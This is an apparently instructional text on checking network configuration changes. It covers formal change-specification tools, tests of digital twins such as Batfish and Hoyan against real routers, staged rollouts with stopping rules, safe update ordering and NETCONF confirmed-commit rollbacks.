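For `preserve`, both transducers copy the paths in the zone and discard the rest, so the equation means that the zone has the same paths before and after. For `any(P)`, the first transducer replaces every old path in the zone with the symbol #. The second replaces every new path in P with # and copies any other new path in the zone. For packets from C to E, the check goes as follows:

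1. The only old path is C-A-E, which the first transducer rewrites as #.
2. The new paths are C-A-E and C-B-drop. The second transducer rewrites C-A-E as # and copies C-B-drop, because that path is not in P.
3. The left side of the equation is {#} and the right side is {#, C-B-drop}. They differ, so the change fails.

Rela represents each side as an automaton and uses a standard algorithm to check whether the two accept the same paths. If they don't, it subtracts each automaton from the other to find the missing and unexpected paths. Here, it would report C-B-drop as an unexpected path.

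The original change also violates `preserve`. Packets that site F sends to E through B used to follow F-B-C-A-E, but B now drops them. The multipath consistency query missed this loss, but Rela finds it even though the engineer's specification doesn't mention traffic between the two sites.

The repaired change, which also connects E to B, passes the rule for traffic from C, but `preserve` also reports that packets from F to E through B now take the direct path F-B-E instead of the detour through C and A. The shorter path is an improvement, so the engineer would add a rule to allow it. Xu and colleagues had to refine specifications in the same way, because the original descriptions were incomplete or the network didn't behave as expected. The refined specifications save work on later attempts and on similar changes.

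### How Rela performed on a large backbone

The researchers first applied Rela to the change that had taken four attempts. For the first attempt, Rela reported 15 violations showing that the traffic had not moved, plus 17 harmless differences, which the researchers then allowed in the specification. For the second attempt, it reported both the wrong path and the damage to other traffic, so they could skip the third attempt and go straight to the version that worked. They already knew the change's history, so this doesn't show how much of the three weeks Rela would have saved.

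They then wrote specifications for all the changes, several tens in total, that the backbone's technical committee had reviewed between June 2023 and January 2024. The committee reviews every complex, high-risk change to the backbone, which has over 1,000 routers.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Changes whose effect on forwarding Rela could express fully | 97% |
| Changes that needed fewer than 10 basic rules | 93% |
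| Changes that needed only one rule, "nothing changes" | half |
| Changes checked in under 20 minutes | 80% |
| Longest check | 150 minutes |

For the remaining 3%, Rela could express only part of the intended effect, mainly because it can't count paths. For example, an operator might want to cap a flow at 128 equal paths because of a hardware limit. A quarter of the changes also had goals that Rela doesn't cover, such as particular configuration settings or labels on BGP routes.

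The 93% figure is high partly because half of the changes were not supposed to affect forwarding. It also leaves out any extra rules for harmless side effects, so real specifications would often be longer. The "nothing changes" rule is still useful, because engineers often reorganise a routing policy without meaning to move any traffic. Xu and colleagues found cases in which such a change would have altered forwarding and could have caused an outage.

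The 20 minutes exclude simulating the two snapshots and calculating paths, which took another 140 minutes, so an engineer would wait up to 2 hours and 40 minutes for most changes. The researchers also lacked the historical forwarding data and ran every specification on one recent snapshot, using a computer with 96 processor cores. A wait of a few hours is still easy to accept for changes that might otherwise take days to read through.

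Rela checks only the paths it receives. In Alibaba Cloud's process, these come from the traffic of the last hour. If nobody had sent a packet from the core to site E in that hour, the path C-B-drop would be missing and the original change could pass. An operator could avoid this by calculating paths for all possible packets, but would then have more harmless differences to deal with. The comparison also assumes that all links stay as they are in the snapshots, so the operator still needs a separate check for failures.

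### Changes to the packets themselves

Rela describes a path as a list of locations, so it can't check what happens to a packet's contents along the way. Suppose the operator of the example network wants to encrypt traffic between C and A. The path to site E is C-A-E both before and after the change, so Rela would pass the change even if the encryption didn't work.

Xu, Kincaid and colleagues (2026), in *Network Change Validation with Relational NetKAT*, replace paths with traces, which record the packet's header fields at each location. The engineer can add a field called `encrypted`, with the value 1 for encrypted packets and 0 for others. Packets to site E should then change like this:

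| | Arriving at C | Arriving at A | Arriving at E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If A did not decrypt the packets, the last value would be 1 and the check would fail. The language's four basic operations let an engineer delete part of a trace, insert a new part, change the packet at every step, or require a condition at one point. Engineers can combine these operations to specify tunnels, which wrap packets in an extra header, and address translation, which rewrites packet addresses. The language covers only devices that treat each packet independently, so it excludes stateful firewalls.

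The check is again an equation between rewritten old traces and rewritten new ones, but packet headers make it much harder to compute. A straightforward method would need a separate state for every possible old packet, and source and destination addresses alone give 2^64 combinations. Relational NetKAT avoids this by exploiting the fact that most changes leave most packets unchanged. If a packet is the same before and after, the program doesn't have to store both versions. Xu and colleagues prove that their translation into automata preserves the meaning of the specification, so a mistake in the result would have to come from the program code or the network description.

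The extra detail makes the check slower. In tests on data from Alibaba Cloud, Relational NetKAT took 47 to 64 times as long as Rela on three kinds of check that both programs support. Its average times were still below 0.4 seconds, and a computer can check different classes of traffic in parallel. An operator could reasonably use Rela for ordinary rerouting and keep Relational NetKAT for changes to tunnels, encryption or address translation.

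### Finding what the checks leave out

A set of checks can pass because it doesn't test the part of the network that is broken. Programmers address a similar problem by measuring how many lines of a program their tests run. NetCov does this for networks by finding the configuration lines that a set of tests uses. In the example, a test of traffic from C to site F would not use the lines on A that set up its BGP session with E. If a set of tests uses 600 of 1,000 lines, the engineer can look at the other 400 to see which tests are missing.

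However, a test can use a line without testing it well. The simple reachability check from C to E follows both of C's links, so it depends partly on B's new line, yet it still passes. Line coverage is therefore better for finding missing tests than for proving that the existing ones are good enough.

SpecLens, the program by Zhang and colleagues, calculates what each configuration line must satisfy to keep a verified property true. Suppose a router needs to reach 10.1.0.0/16 and has this line in a filter for incoming routes:

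```
permit 10.0.0.0/8 ge 8
```

The line accepts routes to any prefix inside 10.0.0.0/8 with a length of at least 8. SpecLens reports that the action must stay "permit", the prefix must cover all of 10.1.0.0/16, and the minimum length can be at most 16. An engineer can therefore narrow the prefix to 10.1.0.0/16, but not to 10.2.0.0/16. A line that has no effect on this property gets no constraint, so the property can't reveal a mistake in that line alone.

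To find these constraints, SpecLens first uses Batfish to compute the stable routes. For each router, it records the neighbours' best routes and the router's choice. It then replaces one value in the configuration with an unknown and uses a solver to find which values lead to the same choice. Because the neighbours' routes are fixed, it can analyze each router separately.

An edit that satisfies its constraint keeps the property true, as long as the verifier's model is right and nothing else changes. An edit that violates the constraint may still be harmless, for example if it moves traffic to a working backup path. Edits can also interact. If two lines accept the same route, an engineer can safely remove either but not both, so SpecLens calculates a joint constraint when someone edits several lines.

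Zhang and colleagues tested SpecLens with 15 network operators and 8 graduate students. Each participant did two tasks with the constraints and two without, deciding in each which of three proposed edits were safe. With the constraints, accuracy was 52% higher on average and participants finished in 23% less time. Accuracy rose by 39% for operators and 164% for students, because operators were already better at the tasks. The accuracy gain was statistically significant only for the two harder tasks, and the time saving for only one of the four. Participants gave SpecLens a usability score of 62, below the usual benchmark of 68, although 70% said they would use it in their daily work.

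On the Internet2 configuration, SpecLens took 10 minutes on average to analyze reachability for one prefix. Only 1.8% of nearly 90,000 lines and values had a constraint. Having so few makes it much easier to find the parts that matter for that prefix, but the other 98% may matter for other prefixes or after a link fails. The current version doesn't cover access lists, so an engineer who edits one still needs a separate forwarding check.

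## Testing the twin against the real network

A change can pass every check on a digital twin and still fail on the real network, for five main reasons.

| Cause | How it shows | Test that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| The calculated model misreads a command | Predicted routes are wrong wherever that command appears | Comparison with the vendor's software in an emulator or with live routers |
| The verifier has a bug | Two programs give different answers for the same forwarding tables, or an answer changes after an upgrade | A second, independent program, and repeated tests on stored networks |
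| The router software has a bug | A router doesn't do what the vendor documented | An emulator running the same software version, and a comparison after the change |
| The snapshot is old or incomplete | The twin lacks routes or links that exist, or contains some that are gone | Comparison with the live configurations, links and routes |
| The network changes after the check | The prediction was right at the time but no longer fits | A new snapshot and a repeated check just before deployment |

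### Undocumented commands in Batfish

Brown and colleagues found that vendor software updates rarely made Batfish's model wrong, though people often worry about this with calculated models. Most of Batfish's errors came from unusual configurations whose meaning the vendors had never documented. For example, an engineer might tell a router to apply a routing policy to a neighbour's routes but misspell the policy's name. The router could then accept all of the neighbour's routes or none of them, and Batfish's developers can only find out by trying it on a router.

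At first they fixed such errors as they came up. By 2019 they were looking for them in advance:

1. Network engineers build small laboratory networks, often in an emulator, with both the recommended configuration and likely deviations from it.
2. They collect the configurations, the routing tables and the results of pings and traceroutes.
3. Batfish calculates the same results from the configurations, and the developers compare the two.

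Batfish's developers also do steps 2 and 3 with live networks when new users start using the tool. They store all the data in a repository and run the comparison every day on every stored network, which shows whether the previous day's edits to Batfish broke anything. The stored data doesn't reflect later changes to a user's network, so operators still need to run their own comparison with current data.

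Another test compares Batfish's two independent packet tracers. One uses binary decision diagrams to follow sets of packets, and the other follows a single packet, much like traceroute. For each place where packets can end up, the test takes one packet from the set calculated by the first tracer and checks that the second traces it to the same place. The test also picks a random packet for each forwarding entry, traces it to its end point, and checks that the set calculated for that end point includes the packet's starting point. This test has found errors in address translation and other complex features. It can't find a wrongly calculated route, because both tracers start from the same forwarding tables.

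Users report few modelling problems, and Brown and colleagues conclude from this that their choice of deviations works well. The low number of reports is fairly weak evidence, since a user who gets a wrong "pass" may never find out.

### Searching for bugs with generated configurations

Birkner, Brodmann and colleagues (2021) built Metha, a program that searches for such errors automatically. It generates configurations, runs them both in the tool it is testing and on virtual routers with Cisco's or Juniper's real software, and compares the routing tables.

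There are far too many configurations to try them all, so Metha tests only the minimum, the maximum and one value in between for each numerical setting. It also covers every combination of values for each pair of settings, rather than for all the settings together. Three on/off settings have eight combinations, but four tests cover all the pairs: all three off, and each of the three ways of turning two on. When the tables differ, Metha removes settings until it has the smallest configuration that still causes the difference. This took 14 extra tests on average.

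Metha found 62 bugs in Batfish and two other tools, NV and C-BGP, and the developers confirmed 59 of them. Most were silent, meaning the tool gave a wrong answer without an error message. In a comparison on Batfish with 1,794 tests each, Metha found 20 bugs, while random configurations with correct syntax exposed 3. Making the configurations meaningful, for example by giving neighbouring routers matching BGP settings, alone raised the number from 3 to 16.

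One bug involved summary routes like those in the example network. A Cisco router generates a BGP summary only if it has a *BGP* route inside the range, but Batfish also accepted other kinds of route. If router B had a static route to site F instead of a BGP route, Batfish would have predicted a summary that the real router would not generate. The engineer would then expect C to share the load, but all the traffic would still go through A.

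Birkner and colleagues show how the same bug can hide a security hole. In their example, a router lacks the access list that should keep its users away from a critical network, but still has an old summary command in its configuration. Batfish wrongly added a discard route for that summary, so its model of the router dropped the forbidden traffic. It therefore reported that the critical network was isolated, when the real router would have let the traffic through.

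Another bug could make a router look free of traffic and safe to restart when it was still in use. Batfish also ignored changes to administrative distance, the setting that decides which protocol's routes take priority, so its forwarding tables could be completely wrong.

The number of bugs doesn't show how often they affect real networks, since a bug matters only to an operator who uses the commands that trigger it. Developers have started to fix the bugs, so current versions probably have fewer of them. The results are still a good reason for an operator to test a tool with the combinations of commands its own routers use, rather than rely on the tool's general reputation.

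### How Hoyan finds differences between vendors

Alibaba Cloud checks changes to its backbone with a system called Hoyan, which now includes Rela. Hoyan models routers from various vendors, and its developers correct the models by comparing them with real routers. *Accuracy, Scalability, Coverage* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2020) describes the first two years of its use. Before the developers accounted for differences between vendors, Hoyan's accuracy compared with the real network was below 60% for 79% of prefixes. After they fixed the differences they found, accuracy was close to 100%. According to *The practice of network verification in Alibaba global WAN*, operators do not tolerate a tool that performs badly, so Hoyan could hardly have stayed in use without these corrections.

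Many of the differences are in default behaviour. Some vendors' routers drop a packet that matches no rule in an access list, while others let it through. That difference potentially affected 87.5% of the devices. Routers also differ in whether they pass on the labels (communities) attached to BGP routes, which potentially affected 64%.

A difference between the twin and the real network can be hard to locate because its effect may appear several routers away. Ye and colleagues give an example with four routers in a row, R1 to R4, and routes to two prefixes.

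1. R1 attaches the label 920 to both routes and sends them to R2.
2. R2 comes from a different vendor and removes all labels by default. Hoyan's model of R2 keeps them.
3. R3 attaches the label 920 to the second route only.
4. A filter between R3 and R4 rejects routes without the label.

Hoyan predicts that the first route reaches R4, but in the real network it never does. An engineer might suspect R4 or the filter, so Hoyan compares extended routing tables, which contain every attribute that can affect the choice of route. The tables show that the first route has already lost its label when it arrives at R3, so the fault must be in the model of R2.

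The second route looks correct in every extended table because R3 puts the missing label back. If it were the only route, the difference would appear only in the messages from R2 to R3, so Hoyan collects those messages too. Once the developers know the cause, they can usually correct the model in tens of minutes. The corrections Ye and colleagues list are 13 to 66 lines long.

Hoyan's developers couldn't test every possible configuration, so they aimed to cover every situation that occurs in the production network. This is a sensible use of their time, but it doesn't cover changes that introduce a command the network has never used. An operator should try such a command in an emulator or a laboratory first.

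### Comparing predictions with measurements every day

*New Evolution of Hoyan* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2017 the backbone had hundreds of routers, Hoyan checked roughly 10,000 important prefixes, and operators were willing to wait hours for a result. By 2024 Hoyan had to simulate over 2,000 routers, around a million prefixes and around a billion traffic flows, and operators wanted results within minutes. The old version needed more than 30 minutes on one server to calculate all the routes. The new version divides the work among ten servers and calculates the routes in 6.6 minutes and the traffic in another 3.6 minutes.

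Every day, Hoyan simulates the current network and compares the results with measurements. For traffic, it compares the predicted load on each link with the measured load. For routes, it uses a monitoring system that has a BGP connection to every router. Because routers normally advertise only their top-ranked routes, this system would receive just one of C's two equal routes in the example network and couldn't show whether C uses both links. Hoyan therefore also queries the live routers, but only for selected prefixes, such as those of important businesses. Alibaba Cloud forbids listing all the routes on a live router because there are too many.

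Load measurements can reveal routing errors that route monitoring misses. On one link, the real traffic was much higher than Hoyan had predicted. Engineers picked a large flow on that link and compared its predicted path with the real one, router by router. Hoyan predicted that one router would split the flow between two equal routes, but the real router sent all of it along one. Unlike the other vendors, that router's vendor treats the internal cost of a route as zero if the route uses a certain kind of tunnel, so the two routes weren't equal.

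Over six months in 2022 and 2023, the comparison found these causes of inaccuracy:

| Where the error was | Share of issues |
|---|---|
| Monitoring data: missing routes, wrong topology, wrong traffic volumes | 53.9% |
| Preparing the data: misread configurations, wrong choice of outside routes | 19.2% |
| Simulation: programming mistakes, vendor differences, unsupported features, order of route updates | 19.2% |
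| Unknown | 7.7% |

Vendor differences caused only 5.8% of the issues. This is consistent with the experience with Batfish, because Brown and colleagues were describing errors in the model itself, and Hoyan's developers had already spent years correcting their model. The percentages would fit a total of 52 issues, so small differences between them mean little. But the large share of issues caused by bad data suggests that an operator with a mature tool should check its data collection first when a prediction is wrong.

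### What Hoyan caught and what it missed

One error that Hoyan prevented depended on a vendor's default behaviour. An operator wanted to move traffic for certain IPv6 prefixes from one internet provider to another. Hoyan confirmed that the traffic would move, but also predicted that the links to the new provider would be overloaded. The operator then added a requirement that all other routes stay the same, and Hoyan found that other IPv6 routes would move too. The operator had typed `ip-prefix` instead of `ipv6-prefix`. On that vendor's routers, `ip-prefix` checks only IPv4 routes and lets all IPv6 routes through. A tool that didn't model this behaviour could have passed the change.

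In 2024, 37.5% of the risks Hoyan detected came from incorrect commands and 34.4% from flaws in the design of the change. Another 15.6% came from old mistakes on routers that the change didn't touch. Reviewers are unlikely to find these mistakes, because the plan is correct and the mistakes have no effect until the change happens.

Yuan and colleagues report that the share of network incidents caused by misconfiguration fell from 56% to 5%. Hoyan may not account for the whole drop, because a share can also fall when other incidents become more common, and the company may have improved other practices over the same years. Ye and colleagues earlier reported a more direct result, that the rate of incidents triggered by updates fell by more than half in Hoyan's second year. Both papers come largely from the company's own engineers, but the reported reductions are large enough that some of the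 benefit is very likely real.

The remaining 5% involves settings that Hoyan doesn't cover, such as the maximum packet size. Hoyan also passed a change that engineers later had to reverse, because the operator had specified the intended effect but forgotten to require that everything else stay the same. Hoyan can now add this requirement by default.

Operators also use Hoyan after a change to look for faults in new vendors' equipment. They simulate the updated network and compare the result with the live network. A difference may come from a fault in the router's software or hardware or from an error in Hoyan, so someone has to investigate before blaming the vendor.

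### When another change lands first

Even an accurate twin can give the wrong answer if its snapshot is out of date. Hoyan prepares its base copy of the network at regular times each day, so a check doesn't include edits made since the last copy. According to Brown and colleagues, changes made outside the normal process are common in most networks.

Two changes can also be safe separately but harmful together. Suppose the example network already has the extra link between site E and router B, but B doesn't announce the summary yet. One engineer checks the new summary line on B, and it passes because B can reach both sites. Another engineer wants to shut down the link between E and B, which carries little traffic, and checks this change against the same snapshot. It also passes, because C still reaches E through A, and B can send packets for E to C along its default route.

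If both changes go ahead, the original blackhole returns, because B announces the summary without having a route to E. Software that checks only for two edits to the same file would miss the conflict, because the first engineer edits B's configuration and the second edits the configuration of E's router.

To prevent this, the operator can store a hash of every configuration with each check result. Just before deployment, software collects the configurations again and compares the hashes. If any have changed, the earlier pass is no longer valid, so the software applies the planned commands to a new snapshot and repeats all the checks. It should do the same if a link has changed state. Routes from the internet change constantly, so it makes more sense to compare only those for prefixes that the planned change could affect.

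If several changes are waiting, the operator can queue them and check each one on a copy that includes all the changes ahead of it. If someone cancels or reverses a change, the operator has to check the later ones again. Hoyan takes about 10 minutes to simulate routes and traffic, so repeating the simulation for 100 changes would take about 17 hours on ten servers, which is a modest amount of computing for a company with a network that size. No other change should go ahead between the final check and deployment.

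### Deciding whether a twin is fit for a class of change

A twin can be accurate for access lists and wrong about summary routes, so an operator should test it separately for each class of change. Experience with Batfish, Metha and Hoyan suggests the following procedure.

1. Define the class narrowly, by the commands, vendors and software versions involved. "New BGP summaries on aggregation routers" is a useful class, while "routing changes" is too broad.
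2. List the results that the checks depend on. For the change to B, these are B's discard route, C's next hops for 10.1.0.0/16 and the loads on C's two links.
3. Replay past changes of the same class. Load the snapshot from before each change, apply the commands, and compare the prediction with the tables that the routers really had afterwards.
4. Test unusual variants in an emulator, including missing policies and misspelled names. Do this before the network uses a command for the first time.
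5. If the twin passes, keep comparing it with the network for as long as it is in use.

Operators need to replay many changes. If an operator replays 30 representative changes and finds no mismatch, the true error rate could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 300 replays and no mismatch, the upper limit is about 1%. Few operators have made 300 similar changes, so emulator tests have to provide part of the evidence.

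For the continuing comparison, these limits seem reasonable:

| What to compare | How often | When to stop relying on the twin |
|---|---|---|
| Configurations and links in the snapshot with the live ones | Before each check and again before deployment | Any difference: take a new snapshot and repeat the check |
| Predicted next hops with those on live routers, including all equal routes | Daily for selected prefixes, and after every change | Any unexplained mismatch that involves the class's commands or routers |
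| Predicted link loads with measured loads | Daily, if the class depends on capacity | An unexplained difference above 10% of the link's capacity, or above the predicted spare capacity if that is smaller |
| Results for stored laboratory networks | Daily, and after every update to the twin | Any unexplained change in a result |
| Emulator results for the class's commands | After every update to the router software | Any mismatch |

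The 10% limit comes from Hoyan, whose engineers investigate links with differences of about that size. This limit is too loose for a link that will be nearly full. If the twin predicts a load of 95%, an error of 6% of the link's capacity could hide an overload.

Allowing no unexplained next-hop mismatches is better than setting a minimum accuracy. A twin that predicts 99.9% of a million routes correctly still has 1,000 errors, which may all come from the same misread command. A mismatch with a known, harmless cause, such as a link that failed while the snapshot was being collected, is acceptable.

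After a mismatch in one class, the operator can still use the twin for classes that don't depend on the same routes or commands. The operator can also keep running it on the affected class to look for problems, since Brown and colleagues found that even a flawed model can reveal serious errors. But a pass shouldn't count towards approving a change in that class until someone has found the cause of the mismatch, fixed it and repeated the replays.

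## Deploying in stages and rolling back automatically

Some faults pass every check on a digital twin and appear only on real routers. In a staged rollout, the operator applies a change to a small part of the network first and extends it to more of the network only if measurements stay good. If they get worse, a rollback returns the routers to their earlier configuration.

### What a small first stage saves

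Operators can express the harm from a fault in customer-minutes, the number of affected customers multiplied by the time. Suppose an operator with one million customers deploys a faulty change everywhere at once and reverses it after 7 minutes:

1,000,000 × 7 = 7,000,000 customer-minutes

If the first stage reaches only 1% of customers, the same fault costs 70,000 customer-minutes.

This benefit disappears if the rollout moves to the next stage before anyone notices the fault. Suppose the stages cover 1%, 10% and 100% of customers, and the operator still needs 7 minutes to find and reverse the fault.

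| Wait before the next stage | Calculation | Customer-minutes |
|---|---|---|
| More than 7 minutes | 10,000 × 7 | 70,000 |
| 5 minutes | 10,000 × 5 + 100,000 × 2 | 250,000 |
| 1 minute | 10,000 × 1 + 100,000 × 1 + 1,000,000 × 5 | 5,110,000 |

With one-minute waits, the rollout has stages but does almost as much harm as a change without them.

### Choosing the first stage

Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites, releases new software to its own employees' traffic first. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the release then goes to growing percentages of customers, starting with free users. This order makes sense commercially because employees can report problems directly and free users have no contract for Cloudflare to breach.

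The first stage also has to resemble the rest of the network. In *Cloudflare outage on December 5, 2025*, Cloudflare (2025) explains that the outage affected only customers who used both an older version of its proxy (the software that handles web requests) and a particular set of firewall rules. The change would have passed a first stage that included no such customers.

Routers differ in the same way, by vendor, software version and role. If a fault affects 5% of an operator's routers, a random first stage of 10 routers contains no affected router about 60% of the time. A better first stage is chosen to include at least one router of each kind that the change will reach. Routers that back each other up, like A and B in the example network, should go in different stages so that one still has the old configuration when the other first gets the new one.

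### Measurements, waiting time and the stopping rule

At Cloudflare, the team that owns a service decides in advance which measurements show success or failure, how the rollout proceeds and what happens if a step fails. Some services need a longer wait between steps, while others have a lower error threshold, even though this causes more false alarms.

The waiting time depends on how much traffic the first stage carries. If 0.1% of connections normally fail and a fault doubles this to 0.2%, the operator would expect 10 failures in 10,000 connections without the fault and 20 with it, but both numbers vary by chance. A rule that stops the rollout at 20 failures would wrongly stop a good change only about 0.3% of the time, but it would miss the fault almost half the time. With 100,000 connections, the expected numbers are 100 and 200, and a rule that stops at 150 would almost never make either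 mistake. If the first stage handles 2,000 connections per minute, it takes 50 minutes to reach 100,000 connections, compared with 5 minutes to reach 10,000.

A smaller first stage therefore needs a longer wait to find subtle faults. Severe faults show up much sooner, so the stopping rule can have two limits. One stops the rollout within seconds if many connections fail, and the other stops it if there is a small rise in failures over the whole wait.

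For the change to router B, a stopping rule could look like this:

- Reverse the change immediately if a test connection to either site fails after working before the change.
- Reverse it if B's discard route starts dropping packets for addresses at E or F.
- Reverse it if C does not have both A and B as next hops within a minute.
- Stop and ask an engineer if the load on either of C's links differs from the prediction by more than 10% of the link's capacity.
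- Treat a missing measurement as a failure, because the change may have cut off the monitoring system.

The choice of measurement matters as much as the limit. Applications usually retry failed connections, so a monitor that counts only final failures would show a much smaller problem at site E than one that counts failed first attempts.

It also helps to compare changed routers with similar unchanged ones at the same time of day. Otherwise, a normal rise in evening traffic can look like the effect of a change made in the afternoon.

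No practical waiting time is long enough to reveal every fault. After the engineer connects site E to both routers, the summary on B works until a link to a site fails, which may be months later. To find that fault, the operator has to check link failures before deployment. A change that affects capacity should stay in its first stage through the busiest hour of the day. Other engineers may change the network during that wait, so the operator needs a new snapshot before the next stage.

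### When one router is already too many

In the example network, the smallest possible first stage is router B. Applying the original change there makes half the flows from C to site E fail, and B also drops every F-to-E packet it receives. Staging can't protect the customers at E because they are affected as soon as this first change takes effect.

The engineer could try to make the stage smaller by configuring C to prefer A's summary over B's. C would then keep sending all its traffic through A. But B would still create the discard route, so it would still drop packets from F to E.

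Test connections can at least find the fault quickly. C's hash sends about half the flows to B, so each test to site E has a 50% chance of taking the working path. If C hashes n different test flows independently, the chance that they all miss the fault is 0.5^n.

| Different flows tested | Chance of missing the fault |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 3% |
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 20 | about 1 in a million |

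Twenty test connections take about a second, so there is little reason to use fewer. They have to differ in their addresses or ports, so twenty pings from C to one address at E count as one test. They also have to go to the right site, since a thousand connections to site F would all succeed.

If a fault affects a share p of the flows, n tests miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. If one of eight equal paths drops packets, it takes 52 tests to bring the chance of missing the fault below 0.1%. A fault that affects a single address may escape any reasonable number of tests. Test connections are therefore useful in addition to verification, but they are a poor replacement for it.

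A change to one router can also harm other organisations' networks. *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026* (Herdes and Strickx, 2026) describes an automated edit to a single Cloudflare router in Miami. The edit removed a list of prefixes from several routing policies because Cloudflare no longer needed to announce them there. In some of those policies, the list helped limit which routes the router could announce. Without it, those policies let the router announce every internal IPv6 route, including routes from other networks that Cloudflare shares among its own routers.

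The router then announced those routes to its neighbours in Miami, which drew in traffic meant for other companies. At the peak, filters on Cloudflare's routers discarded about 12 gigabits per second of it. An engineer reversed the edit by hand after 25 minutes.

Herdes and Strickx note that the edit looks innocent at a glance. It only deletes lines, so a reviewer might well expect fewer announcements. A formal check of which routes can leave the network, like the one Lightyear performs, is a much better defence here than a small first stage. Cloudflare's planned remedies support this view. They include an automatic search for empty policy conditions before deployment, and labels that stop routes from providers and peers from going back out to other networks.

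### The order of the steps

A change can start and end in a correct state and still cause an outage in between. In the repaired version of the example, the engineer connects site E to router B and adds the summary to B's configuration. If B announces the summary first, C immediately starts sending B packets for E that B can't deliver. The original blackhole then lasts until the new connection works. The safe order is:

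1. Connect E to B and start the BGP session between them.
2. Wait until B has a route to 10.1.0.0/17, and test it.
3. Add the summary on B.

A rollback has to undo the steps in reverse order. If the engineer disconnects E from B while B still announces the summary, the blackhole comes back.

The order in which routers change their routes sometimes determines whether packets loop. Suppose routers A and B are linked to each other and to F, and A sends packets for F through B while technicians repair the link from A to F. The technicians next want to work on the link from B to F, so B has to send packets for F through A instead. If B changes first, A and B send the packets back and forth. If A changes first, both routers briefly send packets directly to F, so nothing loops.

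In other cases no order is safe. Suppose both sites connect to both routers, together receive 1,200 megabits per second, and C splits the traffic evenly over its two 1-gigabit links. The operator wants A and B to announce the two site prefixes instead of the summary. Whichever router changes first, C prefers its more specific routes and sends all the traffic over one link, overloading it. The engineer can avoid this by first adding a temporary filter on C that rejects the site prefixes. A and B then both announce the prefixes alongside the summary. When the filter is removed, C starts using the new routes through both routers at nearly the same moment. A and B stop announcing the summary only after that.

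In a common approach called "ships in the night", engineers run the old and new routing configurations together on every router, then switch the routers to prefer the new one, usually one router at a time. According to the *Survey of Consistent Software-Defined Network Updates* (2016), industry guides offer only rules of thumb for the order in which to switch routers, and these don't rule out packet loss.

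Finding an order by hand gets difficult quickly, because ten routers can change in 3.6 million orders. The program in *Toward Synthesis of Network Updates* (Noyes, Warszawski and colleagues, 2014) searches for an order that meets the operator's requirements, such as "no loops", throughout the update. When an order fails, the program uses the counterexample to rule out other orders too. The program worked on networks with a thousand switches when tens of them had to change.

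*Efficient Synthesis of Network Updates* (2014) describes an experiment that sent pings continuously through a simulated network during a change. All the pings failed for an interval during a naive update, but the connection stayed up when the update followed an order that a program had calculated.

Reitblatt and colleagues (2012) proposed a stronger guarantee, per-packet consistency. Every packet follows either the old configuration or the new one from start to finish, and never a mixture. Their method works in two phases:

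1. The switches receive the new forwarding rules alongside the old ones. The new rules apply only to packets with a "new" tag, which no packet has yet.
2. The switches at the edge of the network start tagging incoming packets as "new". Once the last untagged packets have left, the operator deletes the old rules.

This prevents the loop between A and B whatever order the switches change in, because no packet meets an old rule at one switch and a new rule at the other. But the switches need room for two sets of rules at once. *Efficient Synthesis of Network Updates* describes the method as excessive in many settings, since a good order can often protect the properties that matter without this overhead. *Optimal Consistent Network Updates in Polynomial Time* (2016) addresses how to find an order that provides full per-packet consistency while changing each switch at most once. Switches that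 don't depend on each other can then change at the same time.

These methods mostly suit software-defined networks, in which a central program writes the forwarding rules. Snowcap (Schneider, Birkner and Vanbever, 2021) plans configuration updates for whole networks whose routers compute their own rules, like the one in the example. A later planner, Chameleon, addresses the transient states that arise while an operator reconfigures BGP. These states can occur even during a single safe step, because the change takes time to spread and routers that have received the new route may briefly disagree with those that haven't.

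### A router that reverses its own change

If a change cuts off the connection to a router, an engineer cannot log in to undo it, so the router must be able to restore its old configuration without help. The internet standard *NETCONF Protocol* (Enns, 2011; RFC 6241) specifies two optional features for this. The candidate configuration is a separate copy on the router that engineers can edit without affecting traffic. A confirmed commit applies that copy temporarily, and the router restores the old configuration unless it receives a second, confirming command in time.

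For the change to B, deployment software could use them as follows:

1. It locks B's running configuration and the candidate, so that nobody else can edit them.
2. It adds the summary line to the candidate and asks B to validate the result. B checks at least the syntax.
3. It sends a confirmed commit with a time limit of 180 seconds. B either applies the whole candidate or, if any part fails, leaves the running configuration as it was.
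4. It opens 20 test connections to each site and applies the rest of the stopping rule.
5. If everything passes, it sends the confirming commit, and the change becomes permanent.
6. If anything fails, it cancels the commit, and B restores the old configuration immediately.
7. If the software crashes or loses contact with B, it can't send anything, and B restores the old configuration by itself.
8. After a successful change, the software also saves the new configuration as the startup configuration if B stores that separately, and then releases the locks. Without this step, B would load the old version the next time it restarts.

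The default time limit is 600 seconds. By default, B also returns to the old configuration if the session that sent the commit ends early or if B restarts before the confirmation. An engineer can choose to keep the change in place after the session ends, which is useful when the change itself interrupts the connection for a few seconds. B then waits for confirmation until the time limit.

The limit should be a little longer than the tests need. If a first stage of 10,000 customers loses service and the deployment software loses contact at the same moment, the outage could total up to 100,000 customer-minutes with the default limit, but at most 30,000 with a limit of 180 seconds. If the limit is too short, B would reverse a good change before the tests finish. The timer isn't useful for observations that take 50 minutes or a whole day, so the engineer can confirm after the quick tests and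 have monitoring software start an ordinary rollback if a problem appears later.

Each router has its own timer, which can cause trouble when a change involves several routers. Suppose the engineer uses confirmed commits on both E's router and B, and the software crashes before confirming either. If E's router reverts first, the session between E and B goes down while B is still announcing the summary, and the blackhole lasts until B's timer runs out. It is safer to make the connection to E permanent before starting the change on B.

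### When the old configuration does not restore service

Restoring an old configuration can also undo other people's work. Enns warns that a confirmed commit can remove changes from other sessions unless engineers use the locks. A rollback is also dangerous when later changes depend on the one it reverses. Suppose one engineer connects E to B, and a week later another removes the old link between E and A because E no longer needs it. If someone then rolls back the first change, E has no connection, even though B's configuration is exactly what it used to be. The operator should test a late rollback on a new snapshot before applying it, like any other change.

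Some changes destroy information that the old configuration doesn't contain. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, describe an automated cleanup task meant to delete prefixes that customers had asked Cloudflare to remove. Because of a programming mistake, the task requested a list of all customer-owned prefixes instead and began deleting them one after another. It had withdrawn about 1,100 of the 4,306 when an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes.

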